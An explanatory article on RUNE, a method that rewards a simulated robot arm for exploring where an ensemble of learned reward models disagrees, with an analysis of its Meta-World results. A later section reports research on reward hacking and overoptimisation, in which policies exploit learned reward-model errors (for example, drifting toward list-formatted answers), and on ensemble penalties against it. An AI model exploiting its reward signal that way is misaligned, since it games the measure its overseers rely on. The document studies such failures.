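# RUNE: using disagreement between learned reward models to guide exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning

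## How an agent learns a reward from comparisons, and where exploration comes in

RUNE, short for Reward Uncertainty for Exploration, is a method for training an agent, such as a simulated robot arm, from a teacher's judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better. Xinran Liang, Katherine Shu, Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel, all at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR. An agent may need thousands of these judgements, and when the teacher is a person, each one takes up that person's time. RUNE trains several models to estimate the reward and gives the agent a small bonus, which shrinks over time, for going where their estimates disagree, in the hope that the agent will need fewer judgements.

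In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in time steps. At each step it receives a state (for a robot arm, say, the positions of the gripper and nearby objects), takes an action (a movement) and gets back a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

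Someone has to write the formula that produces the reward, which is hard for many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version may well give a high reward to behaviour that leaves the table dirty.

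Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the environment's hand-written reward with a teacher's comparisons. The teacher looks at two segments (short clips of consecutive states and actions) and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The idea predates 2017, when Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated walking robots. They chose comparisons over scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

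### From comparisons to a reward

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent acts in the environment and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy, using a neural network's predicted reward because the environment doesn't provide one. In the second, the teacher compares some new pairs of segments and the reward network trains on all the comparisons so far, which slightly changes the reward the agent uses in the next round.

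Training has to alternate between collecting comparisons and improving the policy, because a better agent reaches situations that the early comparisons never covered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, and the policy then pushed that part to extremes. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to endless rallies.

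To get from "this clip is better" to a number for each state and action, most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the predicted reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments. The model adds up the predicted rewards over each segment and turns the two totals into a probability that the teacher prefers the first:

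$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for the first segment and 2 for the second. Then the predicted probability that the first is preferred is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 13 and 12 would give the same result. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

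The reward network then trains as a classifier, with the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \left( y_1 \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + y_2 \log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons collected, and $y_1$ is 1 and $y_2$ is 0 if the teacher preferred the first segment (the other way round for the second). In the example, if the teacher does prefer the first segment, the loss on that comparison is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the teacher prefers the second, it is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and training pulls the two totals towards each other and then past each other.

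Each answer carries very little information. The segments in the RUNE experiments are 50 steps long, and the teacher judges each segment as a whole, without indicating which moment made one better. The loss pushes up the predicted reward equally at every step of the preferred segment, so the network has to fit many overlapping comparisons to learn that, for example, touching the door handle mattered and the wobble beforehand did not. Many different reward functions also fit the same set of answers. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any prediction, because both segments are the same length. To limit this ambiguity, Liang and colleagues squash each predicted reward into the range from −1 to 1.

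### What comparisons cost, and who makes them

In the 2017 experiments, contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long, and a full training run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Liang and colleagues allow up to 10,000 comparisons to teach a simulated arm a single task, opening a drawer. At the contractors' pace, that would take about 8 to 14 hours of uninterrupted work.

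Collecting comparisons from a teacher is still a burden. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use a lightweight image-and-text model to label the pairs it can handle and send only the doubtful ones to the teacher. This cuts the number of teacher comparisons by 50 to 80 per cent on robot-arm tasks. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the human teacher with a large vision-language model. They find that relying on this model is also a burden, because every query takes computing time and the model often gives no preference between clips that look alike.

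Most research on feedback efficiency, meaning how well an agent performs for a given number of comparisons, replaces the human teacher with a scripted teacher, a program with access to a true reward function that the agent never sees. The program adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the one with the higher total. It answers instantly and for free, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. They can also use the true reward to measure exactly how well the agent did. The RUNE experiments use a scripted teacher.

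A scripted teacher of this kind never makes a mistake, which is a serious simplification. Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted teachers on simulated robots and found that human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, with one exception. On a four-legged walker, people did better than the program, apparently because they had been instructed to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built deliberately flawed scripted teachers for *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another chooses more randomly the closer the two clips are, and a third gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. The algorithms they tested performed well with teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with teachers that gave wrong answers.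 Results from an error-free teacher are therefore best read as an upper range for what the same number of human comparisons would achieve.

### PEBBLE, the algorithm RUNE builds on

RUNE is an addition to an existing training loop. In most of its experiments, that loop is *PEBBLE* (2021), which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published a year earlier. Two of the three also co-wrote RUNE.

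PEBBLE starts with unsupervised pre-training, before the teacher compares any clips. A policy with random starting weights makes a robot arm twitch aimlessly, and a teacher can convey almost nothing by choosing between two clips of twitching. During pre-training (9,000 steps in the RUNE experiments), the agent's only goal is to visit as wide a spread of states as possible. Formally, it maximises the entropy of the states it visits, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, which is large when no state is much more common than the others. Since $p(s)$ cannot be computed directly for a robot arm, PEBBLE instead sets the reward for a state to the logarithm of its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among states already visited, so the reward is higher for states far from those seen so far. By the end, the arm moves in varied ways, and the first pairs of clips differ enough to be worth comparing.

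The policy then trains with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, meaning it can learn from experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy. The agent stores every step it takes in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and then discard it. This wastes data but suits a reward that keeps changing. Soft actor-critic has much better sample efficiency (performance for a given number of environment steps), but it works poorly when the reward changes, a weakness that PEBBLE later has to correct.

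The reward model is an ensemble of three networks trained on the same comparisons. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different random batches, so their predictions end up close where the comparisons tightly constrain the reward and can differ elsewhere. The agent trains on the average of the three predictions.

The ensemble also helps choose the questions. In disagreement sampling, which the RUNE experiments use, the algorithm draws a large batch of segment pairs at random from the replay buffer. Each network predicts the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment of each pair, and the algorithm sends the teacher the pairs on which those probabilities vary most. If the three networks give 90%, 50% and 20% for one pair and 75%, 73% and 70% for another, the teacher gets the first pair, because any answer will contradict at least one network.

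The evidence for this way of choosing is mixed. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017, called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than random choice. Lee and colleagues found that both it and a related scheme that uses the uncertainty of a single predictor beat random choice on a simulated four-legged walker.

PEBBLE keeps the rewards used by soft actor-critic up to date by relabelling. Every time the reward networks change, it recomputes the reward stored with each past step in the replay buffer. Suppose the arm brushed a door handle early in training and the networks gave that step a reward of 0.1, but several hundred comparisons later they would give it 0.6. Without relabelling, the policy would keep learning from the outdated 0.1, alongside rewards computed by newer versions of the networks. Relabelling makes all past experience reflect the latest estimate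 of what the teacher wants, and it needs no extra steps in the environment.

### What the teacher never gets to see

A teacher can compare only what the agent has already done. If the gripper has never touched the door handle, the buffer holds no clip of a handle turning, and no method of choosing questions can show the teacher one. Disagreement sampling finds the best available question, but all the available questions may be poor. The problem also reinforces itself, because a policy trained on the current reward networks tends to repeat behaviour those networks already score highly. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) describes the result as a run of similar queries from which the reward model learns less and less. Wu and colleagues describe a circular problem in which the agent needs a reward to produce behaviour related to the task, but needs comparisons of such behaviour to learn the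 reward.

Before RUNE, work on feedback efficiency had concentrated on the choice of questions and the starting policy. In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had the agent begin by imitating expert demonstrations, which are often expensive or impossible to get. PEBBLE used pre-training instead, which needs no demonstrations but stops before the first comparison and treats all unfamiliar states alike, whether or not they are relevant to the task.

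Exploration bonuses, also called intrinsic rewards, were already a common remedy in reinforcement learning for agents that explore too little. In the general form given by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the task reward $e_t$ at each step is replaced with $e_t + i_t$, where the bonus $i_t$ is higher in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. When there are few states, the bonus can be based on visit counts, for instance $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state visited $n$ times. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same state, so other methods train a network to predict something about the agent's experience, such as the next state, and give a bonus proportional to the prediction error, which shrinks as similar experience accumulates. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may get stuck watching television static, which never becomes predictable.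 A bonus that never fades can also pull the final policy away from the best one, which is why the definition in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the bonus by a factor that can shrink over time. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly may miss the most informative experience available. In their example, several standard bonuses lead the agent to play with a display of random digits when it could have checked whether an alarm will ever ring.

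Liang and colleagues brought this remedy into preference-based learning, and they present RUNE as the first demonstration that exploration improves the sample and feedback efficiency of such learning. That claim is a little too broad, since PEBBLE's pre-training is already a form of exploration and soft actor-critic keeps some randomness in the policy throughout. RUNE's new element was a bonus that stays active while the teacher is answering and depends on those answers. An ordinary bonus would send the arm to any corner of the table it had not yet visited, whereas RUNE computes its bonus from the spread in the predictions of the three reward networks that PEBBLE was already training.

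## How RUNE computes the bonus and what the bonus measures

RUNE takes two numbers from the reward ensemble for each state and action. The mean of the predicted rewards is the agent's ordinary reward, exactly as in PEBBLE. The standard deviation of the same predictions, or reward disagreement, supplies the exploration bonus. The agent trains on the sum

$$r^{\text{total}}_t(s,a) = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s,a) + \beta_t \cdot \hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a)$$

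where, for $N$ networks with predictions $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_N$ (three networks in most of the experiments),

$$\hat r_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat r_i - \hat r_{\text{mean}}\right)^2}$$

Liang and colleagues call this the empirical standard deviation and don't specify whether to divide by $N$ or by $N-1$. With three networks, dividing by $N-1$ would make every bonus about 22% larger. The figures below are calculated by dividing by $N$.

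The weight $\beta_t$ sets how much the bonus counts at training step $t$, and it shrinks exponentially:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

Liang and colleagues start the bonus weight at $\beta_0 = 0.05$, try three decay rates, $\rho$ = 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and report the best results. The weight halves about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps, respectively.

The bonus is small. Each prediction lies between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 1 and the initial bonus stays below 0.05. On a single step, it can only reverse the order of two actions whose mean rewards are close. Over many steps it can matter more, because the agent maximises the total of future rewards, with each step counting 1% less than the one before. A steady bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to about 1, as much as one step at the maximum reward. The arm can therefore learn to pass through several unremarkable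 states to reach a region where the networks disagree.

### A worked example

Suppose the gripper is next to a door handle and can take one of two actions. The three networks predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for action A, and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for action B. B has a slightly higher mean (0.51 against 0.50), but the networks disagree far more about A, with a standard deviation of 0.245 against 0.008.

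At the start of training, A's total is 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.245 = 0.5122 and B's is 0.5104. Based on this step alone, the agent chooses A, the action whose value is uncertain. With $\rho$ = 0.0001, the weight falls to 0.0184 after 10,000 steps. A's total is then 0.5045 and B's is 0.5102, so the agent chooses B, even if the networks' predictions for both actions are unchanged. The switch happens after about 1,700 steps, compared with about 170 at the fastest decay rate and 17,000 at the slowest.

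### One round of training

The full algorithm adds only a few lines to PEBBLE. After the unsupervised pre-training, it repeats these steps:

1. At regular intervals there is a feedback session, in which the teacher compares new pairs of segments.
2. The three reward networks train on the comparisons collected so far.
3. The algorithm goes through the entire replay buffer and recomputes the mean and the standard deviation stored with every past step.
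4. To update the policy, it draws a random batch of 512 stored steps, multiplies each standard deviation by the current $\beta_t$, adds the mean, and passes the totals to soft actor-critic.
5. The arm acts in the environment and the new steps go into the buffer. Policy updates and acting then alternate until the next feedback session.

*PEBBLE* relabels only the predicted reward for each stored transition. RUNE also has to relabel the standard deviation of the reward models' predictions. Otherwise, the policy would still get a bonus for exploring where the models used to disagree, even after the teacher's feedback had resolved the disagreement.

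RUNE applies the weight $\beta_t$ when it draws a batch, rather than storing it in the buffer, so early and recent steps get the same reduced weight. The bonus adds little computation because PEBBLE already needed all three predictions to take their mean.

The decay rate strongly affects how much later feedback can influence exploration. Liang and colleagues list an "interaction time" of 10,000, apparently the number of environment steps between feedback sessions. If $t$ counts the same steps, then at the fastest decay rate $\beta_t$ falls to about 0.000002 by the second session. The teacher's first batch of answers would then shape nearly all the exploration driven by the bonus, and later answers would barely affect it. At the slowest rate, the weight is still 0.0184 after ten such intervals, so the bonus can respond to many rounds of feedback.

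### Visits alone don't lower the bonus

Most exploration bonuses shrink as the agent keeps visiting a place. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and used the variance of their predictions as the bonus. Each step the agent takes reveals the state that actually followed, and the networks train on it, so their predictions converge and the bonus falls. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) relies on the same process, and its networks should make identical predictions once the agent has explored the whole environment.

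A reward network learns only from the teacher's comparisons, not from the environment, and it stays fixed between feedback sessions. Even if the arm pressed the handle a thousand times between sessions, the standard deviation for the same state and action would not change. The bonus may stay high after the next session too, if none of the clips the teacher sees shows the handle or anything like it. Liang and colleagues report 50 pairs per session for the door tasks, so the teacher sees 100 clips covering at most 5,000 steps, while the buffer grows by 10,000 steps between sessions.

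RUNE's bonus can be small for unfamiliar behavior that is irrelevant to the task. If earlier comparisons have trained all three reward networks to predict low reward for waving in empty air, the bonus for waving in a new corner is almost zero.

Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, had already complained that bonuses unconnected to reward can draw exploration towards irrelevant parts of the environment. Pieter Abbeel is an author of both that paper and RUNE. Their method trains ten networks to estimate an action's Q-value, the total future reward that follows from it, and picks the action with the highest value of

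$$\tilde\mu(s,a) + \lambda \cdot \tilde\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten estimates and $\lambda$ is 0.1. On 49 Atari games, it scored highest of the four algorithms they compared in 30.

The formula looks almost the same as RUNE's, but Chen and colleagues use the uncertainty only when choosing an action and leave the reward unchanged. RUNE adds the uncertainty to the reward, so the policy learns to seek out disagreement in advance. The Atari agent also receives a real score from the game whenever it acts, so trying an uncertain action gives the networks evidence about its value. RUNE's agent gets no such evidence until the teacher gives feedback.

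RUNE keeps PEBBLE's disagreement sampling, which selects pairs of finished clips. The bonus is computed at each step and affects which clips the agent will produce. The two can complement each other, since a robot arm that goes where the reward networks disagree is likely to produce clips worth asking a person to compare.

That help ends when the feedback budget runs out. After the last session the networks stop changing, so the standard deviation for any state and action is fixed, and only the decay of $\beta_t$ shrinks the bonus. For closing a door, Liang and colleagues list 1,000 comparisons at 50 per session, which makes 20 sessions, or roughly 200,000 steps. At the slowest decay rate, the weight at that point is still about 0.007, or 14% of its starting value, so the agent continues to receive a small bonus for visiting states the teacher will never judge. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues,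 2026) avoids this. While comparisons remain, its agent plans its movements using a score that includes reward uncertainty. Once the budget runs out, it follows an ordinary learned policy with no uncertainty term.

### Disagreement where no feedback is missing

Liang and colleagues justify the bonus by arguing that high variance among the reward networks for a state and action means the teacher has given less feedback on that pair. They also expect the bonus to converge to zero as comparisons accumulate. Both claims are plausible as rough tendencies, but neither follows from the formulas. The causes of disagreement described next are inferred from the formulas, and Liang and colleagues did not measure how much of the disagreement in their trained networks comes from them.

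Adding a constant to all of one network's rewards doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but it can change the bonus. For example, three networks might differ only by a constant, with the first always 0.3 below the second and the third always 0.3 above it. They predict the same answer to every question the teacher could be asked, so disagreement sampling finds no disagreement among them. Their rewards still have a standard deviation of 0.245 for every state and action, as high as for action A in the worked example, and no number of comparisons will reduce it.

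An offset that is the same everywhere does little harm, because every step earns an equal bonus and the agent isn't steered toward any particular behavior. A constant offset causes trouble when it mixes with real uncertainty. Suppose the teacher has compared many clips of the arm moving over the table and none of the arm pressing the handle. For a typical table movement, the three networks predict −0.3, 0 and 0.3, although they agree on which table movements are better. For pressing the handle, all three happen to predict 0.

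RUNE then gives a bonus for the table and none for the handle. But over a 50-step clip, the handle's predicted total reward is 15 higher than the table's under the first network, equal under the second and 15 lower under the third, so the predicted chances that the teacher prefers the handle are almost 1, exactly 0.5 and almost 0. Disagreement sampling would readily select this pair if the buffer held a clip of the handle being pressed. The bonus was supposed to lead the arm to produce that clip, but here it pushes the arm toward the table.

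This is an extreme case, chosen to show that the bonus can point in the wrong direction. Squashing the predictions into the range from −1 to 1 makes large offsets less likely, but they are still possible. For example, rewards that vary between 0 and 0.3 could all shift by the same amount, down as far as −1 or up as far as 1, without changing any comparison.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into the same problem with reward models for language models, which score a response to a prompt. People compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt leaves its own constant free. If different models settle on different constants, taking the median or minimum of their scores makes no sense. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a term to the training loss,

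$$\eta \cdot \left(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\right)^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The term pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which gives all the models a common reference point. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure reward uncertainty in language models, includes the same kind of term when it trains ensembles. RUNE's published loss has no equivalent. An adapted version, applied to segment totals, looks like a cheap thing to try.

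Scale is a separate problem. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number keeps clips in the same order but changes how confident the Bradley–Terry model is in that order. For example, doubling them turns a predicted probability of 0.73 into 0.88. A scripted teacher that never makes a mistake always prefers the better clip, so we can't tell from its answers which probability is right.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change error-free comparisons. They also prove that a teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward. If the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, their frequency shows how far apart the rewards of two clips are, which fixes the scale. This second proof requires unlimited data and comparisons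 between clips of any length, and Skalse and colleagues leave restricted lengths to future work, so the proof does not cover RUNE's finite set of 50-step comparisons.

When the reward networks differ only in scale, the bonus is larger for actions whose predicted reward is far from zero, including actions to which every network assigns a very negative reward. If three networks predict rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for one action and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for another, all three rank the first action higher by the same ratio. Yet the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.245 for the first action and 0.041 for the second.

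Mistakes by the teacher also make the bonus harder to interpret. Nabail and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and doesn't go away with more data. They regard plain ensemble disagreement as a mixture of both, and for the reward they use the Jensen–Rényi divergence to isolate the epistemic part. This may help when a teacher gives inconsistent answers, but it would not remove a constant offset between networks, which still counts as disagreement.

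### Agreement where feedback is missing

The opposite error, a low bonus where the learned reward is wrong, is harder to detect because the networks may all be wrong in the same way. RUNE's three networks share an architecture and learn from the same comparisons. If every preferred clip so far showed the gripper held high, all three may learn to reward height. They would then give similarly high rewards to a gripper held far above the door, and the bonus there would be close to zero even though no comparison has covered that state.

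Eisenstein and colleagues saw this happen in language models. They trained ensembles of five reward models, then trained a language model to maximise the ensemble's score. In one experiment, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data were lists. After training, roughly half of the language model's answers were lists. The ensemble did not flag the change because all its members gave lists higher scores. They cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data.

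Overconfidence about states far from anything the teacher has judged is a problem for exploration, because those are the states a bonus most needs to find. RUNE's output range may make this worse, since networks that extrapolate strongly in the same direction will all output values near 1, or all near −1, and so will barely disagree. Reward disagreement is therefore aUsable hint about where feedback would help, but low disagreement doesn't guarantee that the networks predict the reward correctly.

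### Bonus or penalty

Much of the work on language models subtracts disagreement from the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models, froze them, and scored each response by the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its variance. This stops a language model from exploiting one reward model's mistake. When they used the score to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimisation, in which predicted reward rises while true quality falls. With reinforcement learning, the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, instead restrict how far the policy can move towards responses with uncertain rewards. In their three-option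 toy problem, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) shrinks uncertain rewards smoothly instead of subtracting a fixed multiple of the variance.

A bonus for disagreement suits a reward model that is still learning, while a penalty suits a frozen one. In the worked example, action A might really be worth 0.8 or only 0.2. While the teacher is still answering, trying A produces a clip that the teacher can compare with another. The comparison can expose an overestimate, and the mistake wastes only a few steps. With a frozen reward model, nothing will correct the estimate, and a bonus only encourages the agent to rely on the predictions most likely to be wrong. Subtracting half the variance, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues when picking among responses,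 gives A a score of 0.47 and leaves B at 0.51, so the agent chooses B, whose estimate is less uncertain.

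## What the original robotic manipulation experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a widely used benchmark. It has 50 tasks for one arm at a table, such as opening a door, closing a window or sweeping a puck into a hole. At each step the agent receives 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the objects, and outputs four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to squeeze its fingers. An attempt usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a set distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

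Each task also has a hand-written reward between 0 and 10, which the scripted teacher uses to choose its answers. Yu and colleagues built these rewards from partial credit for reaching, grasping and placing, so that ordinary reinforcement learning could solve every task. The teacher can therefore rank two failed attempts, for example by preferring the clip in which the gripper gets closer to the door handle. Exploration would be much harder if the teacher recognised only an open door. Lee and colleagues chose graded rewards for *B-Pref* partly to avoid that difficulty, but it is the most important one for testing an exploration method.

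Meta-World has had more than one set of rewards. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that new rewards had replaced the original ones without documentation. On a task where the arm picks up and places a puck, the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10. One algorithm that learns ten tasks at once succeeded 71% of the time with the old rewards and 85% with the new. A redesigned reward can also change which clip a scripted teacher prefers. Liang and colleagues don't state which set they used, so it is safer to compare their success rates with each other than with those in another paper.

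Most of the experiments add RUNE to PEBBLE, with three reward networks and an error-free scripted teacher. Each result is the mean of five training runs. No human gave feedback, and the choice of teacher can change how methods compare. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with scripted preferences than with human ones, while two others gave similar results with both.

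### Learning speed against three other bonuses

Liang and colleagues compared the sample efficiency of RUNE, plain PEBBLE, and PEBBLE with each of three other exploration bonuses, none of which depends on the teacher's answers. The state-entropy bonus is based on the distance from a state to the $k$-th nearest of 512 randomly chosen past states. It closely resembles PEBBLE's pre-training reward but stays on while the teacher is answering. The dynamics-disagreement bonus, from Pathak and colleagues, uses the variance of five networks' predictions of the next state. The third bonus, ICM, is proportional to a single such network's prediction error.

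The exploration methods were tested on Door Close with 1,000 preference comparisons, Door Open with 5,000 and Drawer Open with 10,000. All three rival bonuses helped the arm learn in fewer environment steps than plain PEBBLE, and RUNE helped most. Liang and colleagues show these results only as learning curves and don't quantify the gaps. Since every bonus helped, part of RUNE's gain over PEBBLE probably comes from exploring more, and only its lead over the other bonuses is evidence for using reward disagreement in particular.

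On these three tasks, RUNE's exploration bonus mostly helps the arm reach roughly the same success rates sooner. By the end of training, PEBBLE without the bonus reaches a success rate of 0.98 on Drawer Open with 10,000 comparisons, and 1.0 on the other two tasks with the same budget or a smaller one. Learning faster saves time and wear on a real robot, but it reduces the teacher's work only if the questions also stop sooner.

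The appendix adds Pick Place, a harder task in which the arm has to grip a puck and carry it to a goal. RUNE again did better than the rival bonuses, but this comparison uses total reward per episode. Yu and colleagues defined a separate success measure because the reward doesn't directly indicate success. An arm earns some reward for reaching and gripping the puck, even if it never carries it to the goal, so RUNE's higher reward may reflect better partial attempts.

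Tuning is unlikely to explain why RUNE outperformed the other exploration bonuses. Liang and colleagues tried the same three decay rates for every bonus and reported the best results. For state entropy, they also tried two values of $k$, which gave it six settings compared with RUNE's three.

The starting weight is a bigger worry because it was 0.05 for all four bonuses, which come in different units. Suppose the five dynamics networks' predictions of the gripper's next position have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If positions are in metres, the variance is 0.0001, whereas the reward disagreement for action A in the earlier worked example was 0.245. A weight that suits RUNE could therefore make the dynamics networks' bonus negligible, unless the code rescales that bonus, which the paper doesn't mention. The comparison would have been fairer if the starting weight had also been tuned for each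 bonus.

### Final success with fewer comparisons

Liang and colleagues measured feedback efficiency by training agents with two feedback budgets, one half the size of the other, and recording the success rate at the end of training. With the smaller budget, the teacher stops answering earlier and the agent continues training without new feedback.

The researchers also added RUNE to PrefPPO, Lee and colleagues' version of the 2017 algorithm by Christiano and colleagues. PrefPPO trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy algorithm. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

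| Task | Base algorithm | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | PEBBLE | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 |
| Drawer Open | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | PEBBLE | 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Unlock | PEBBLE | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
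| Door Open | PEBBLE | 4,000 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Door Open | PEBBLE | 2,000 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0 |
| Door Close | PEBBLE | 1,000 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Door Close | PEBBLE | 500 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |
| Window Close | PEBBLE | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 |
| Window Close | PEBBLE | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press | PrefPPO | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Button Press | PrefPPO | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

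The mean is higher with RUNE in 12 of the 14 rows, and in the other two both versions score 1. On all seven tasks, PEBBLE with RUNE did at least as well on the smaller budget as plain PEBBLE did with twice as many comparisons. On Window Close, for example, RUNE reached 0.99 with 500 comparisons and plain PEBBLE reached 0.94 with 1,000. Taken at face value, these results mean that the teacher needs to make only half as many comparisons with RUNE.

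However, halving the budget often did little harm even without RUNE. PEBBLE's score stayed at 0.8 on Sweep Into and fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 on Door Unlock. In five of the twelve PEBBLE rows, PEBBLE alone scored 0.94 or more, which left almost no room for improvement. A better test would have used much smaller budgets, at which PEBBLE clearly fails.

Liang and colleagues conclude that RUNE beats other exploration methods in both sample and feedback efficiency, but they did not vary the feedback budget for those other methods. A state entropy bonus might also have matched PEBBLE's results with half the comparisons.

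### How much depends on a single run

Several of the gaps may be due to one bad run. Five success rates can give 0.8 ± 0.4 only if four are at or near 1 and the fifth is at or near 0. So on Door Close with 500 comparisons, PEBBLE succeeded in four runs and failed in one, while RUNE succeeded in all five. If the two methods were equally reliable, a single failure among the ten runs would be equally likely to occur with either one.

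The same goes for Sweep Into with 10,000 comparisons. On Door Open with 2,000, PEBBLE's 0.9 ± 0.2 is what four perfect runs and one at 0.5 would produce. Its 0.86 ± 0.28 on Window Close with 500 fits four perfect runs and one at 0.3. One entry, 0.98 ± 0.08, must be a mistake or come from a different calculation, because five success rates that average 0.98 and can't exceed 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.05.

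No single factor of that kind explains the Button Press results, but they are noisy. With 10,000 comparisons, RUNE leads by 0.16, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.2.

Lee and colleagues used ten runs in *B-Pref* and reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. A rough equivalent for five runs is to drop the best and the worst, which would give PEBBLE a score of about 1 on Door Close with 500 comparisons, the same as RUNE. Dropping the worst run is debatable here, since a method that fails one time in five is worse than one that never fails. But five runs are too few to distinguish them, because a method with that failure rate still has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

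RUNE's consistent lead across tasks is stronger evidence than any single row, because chance alone would sometimes favour PEBBLE. Tuning weakens this argument, since plain PEBBLE has no decay rate to tune. Liang and colleagues don't explain exactly how they chose RUNE's decay rates, but suppose the bonus did nothing and they picked the best of three rates separately for each task, using the same runs they reported. RUNE would then have three chances to beat PEBBLE's one, so it would lead on a given task 75% of the time and on all seven about 13% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that RUNE probably does improve feedback efficiency on these tasks, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

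### Fewer questions per session and more reward networks

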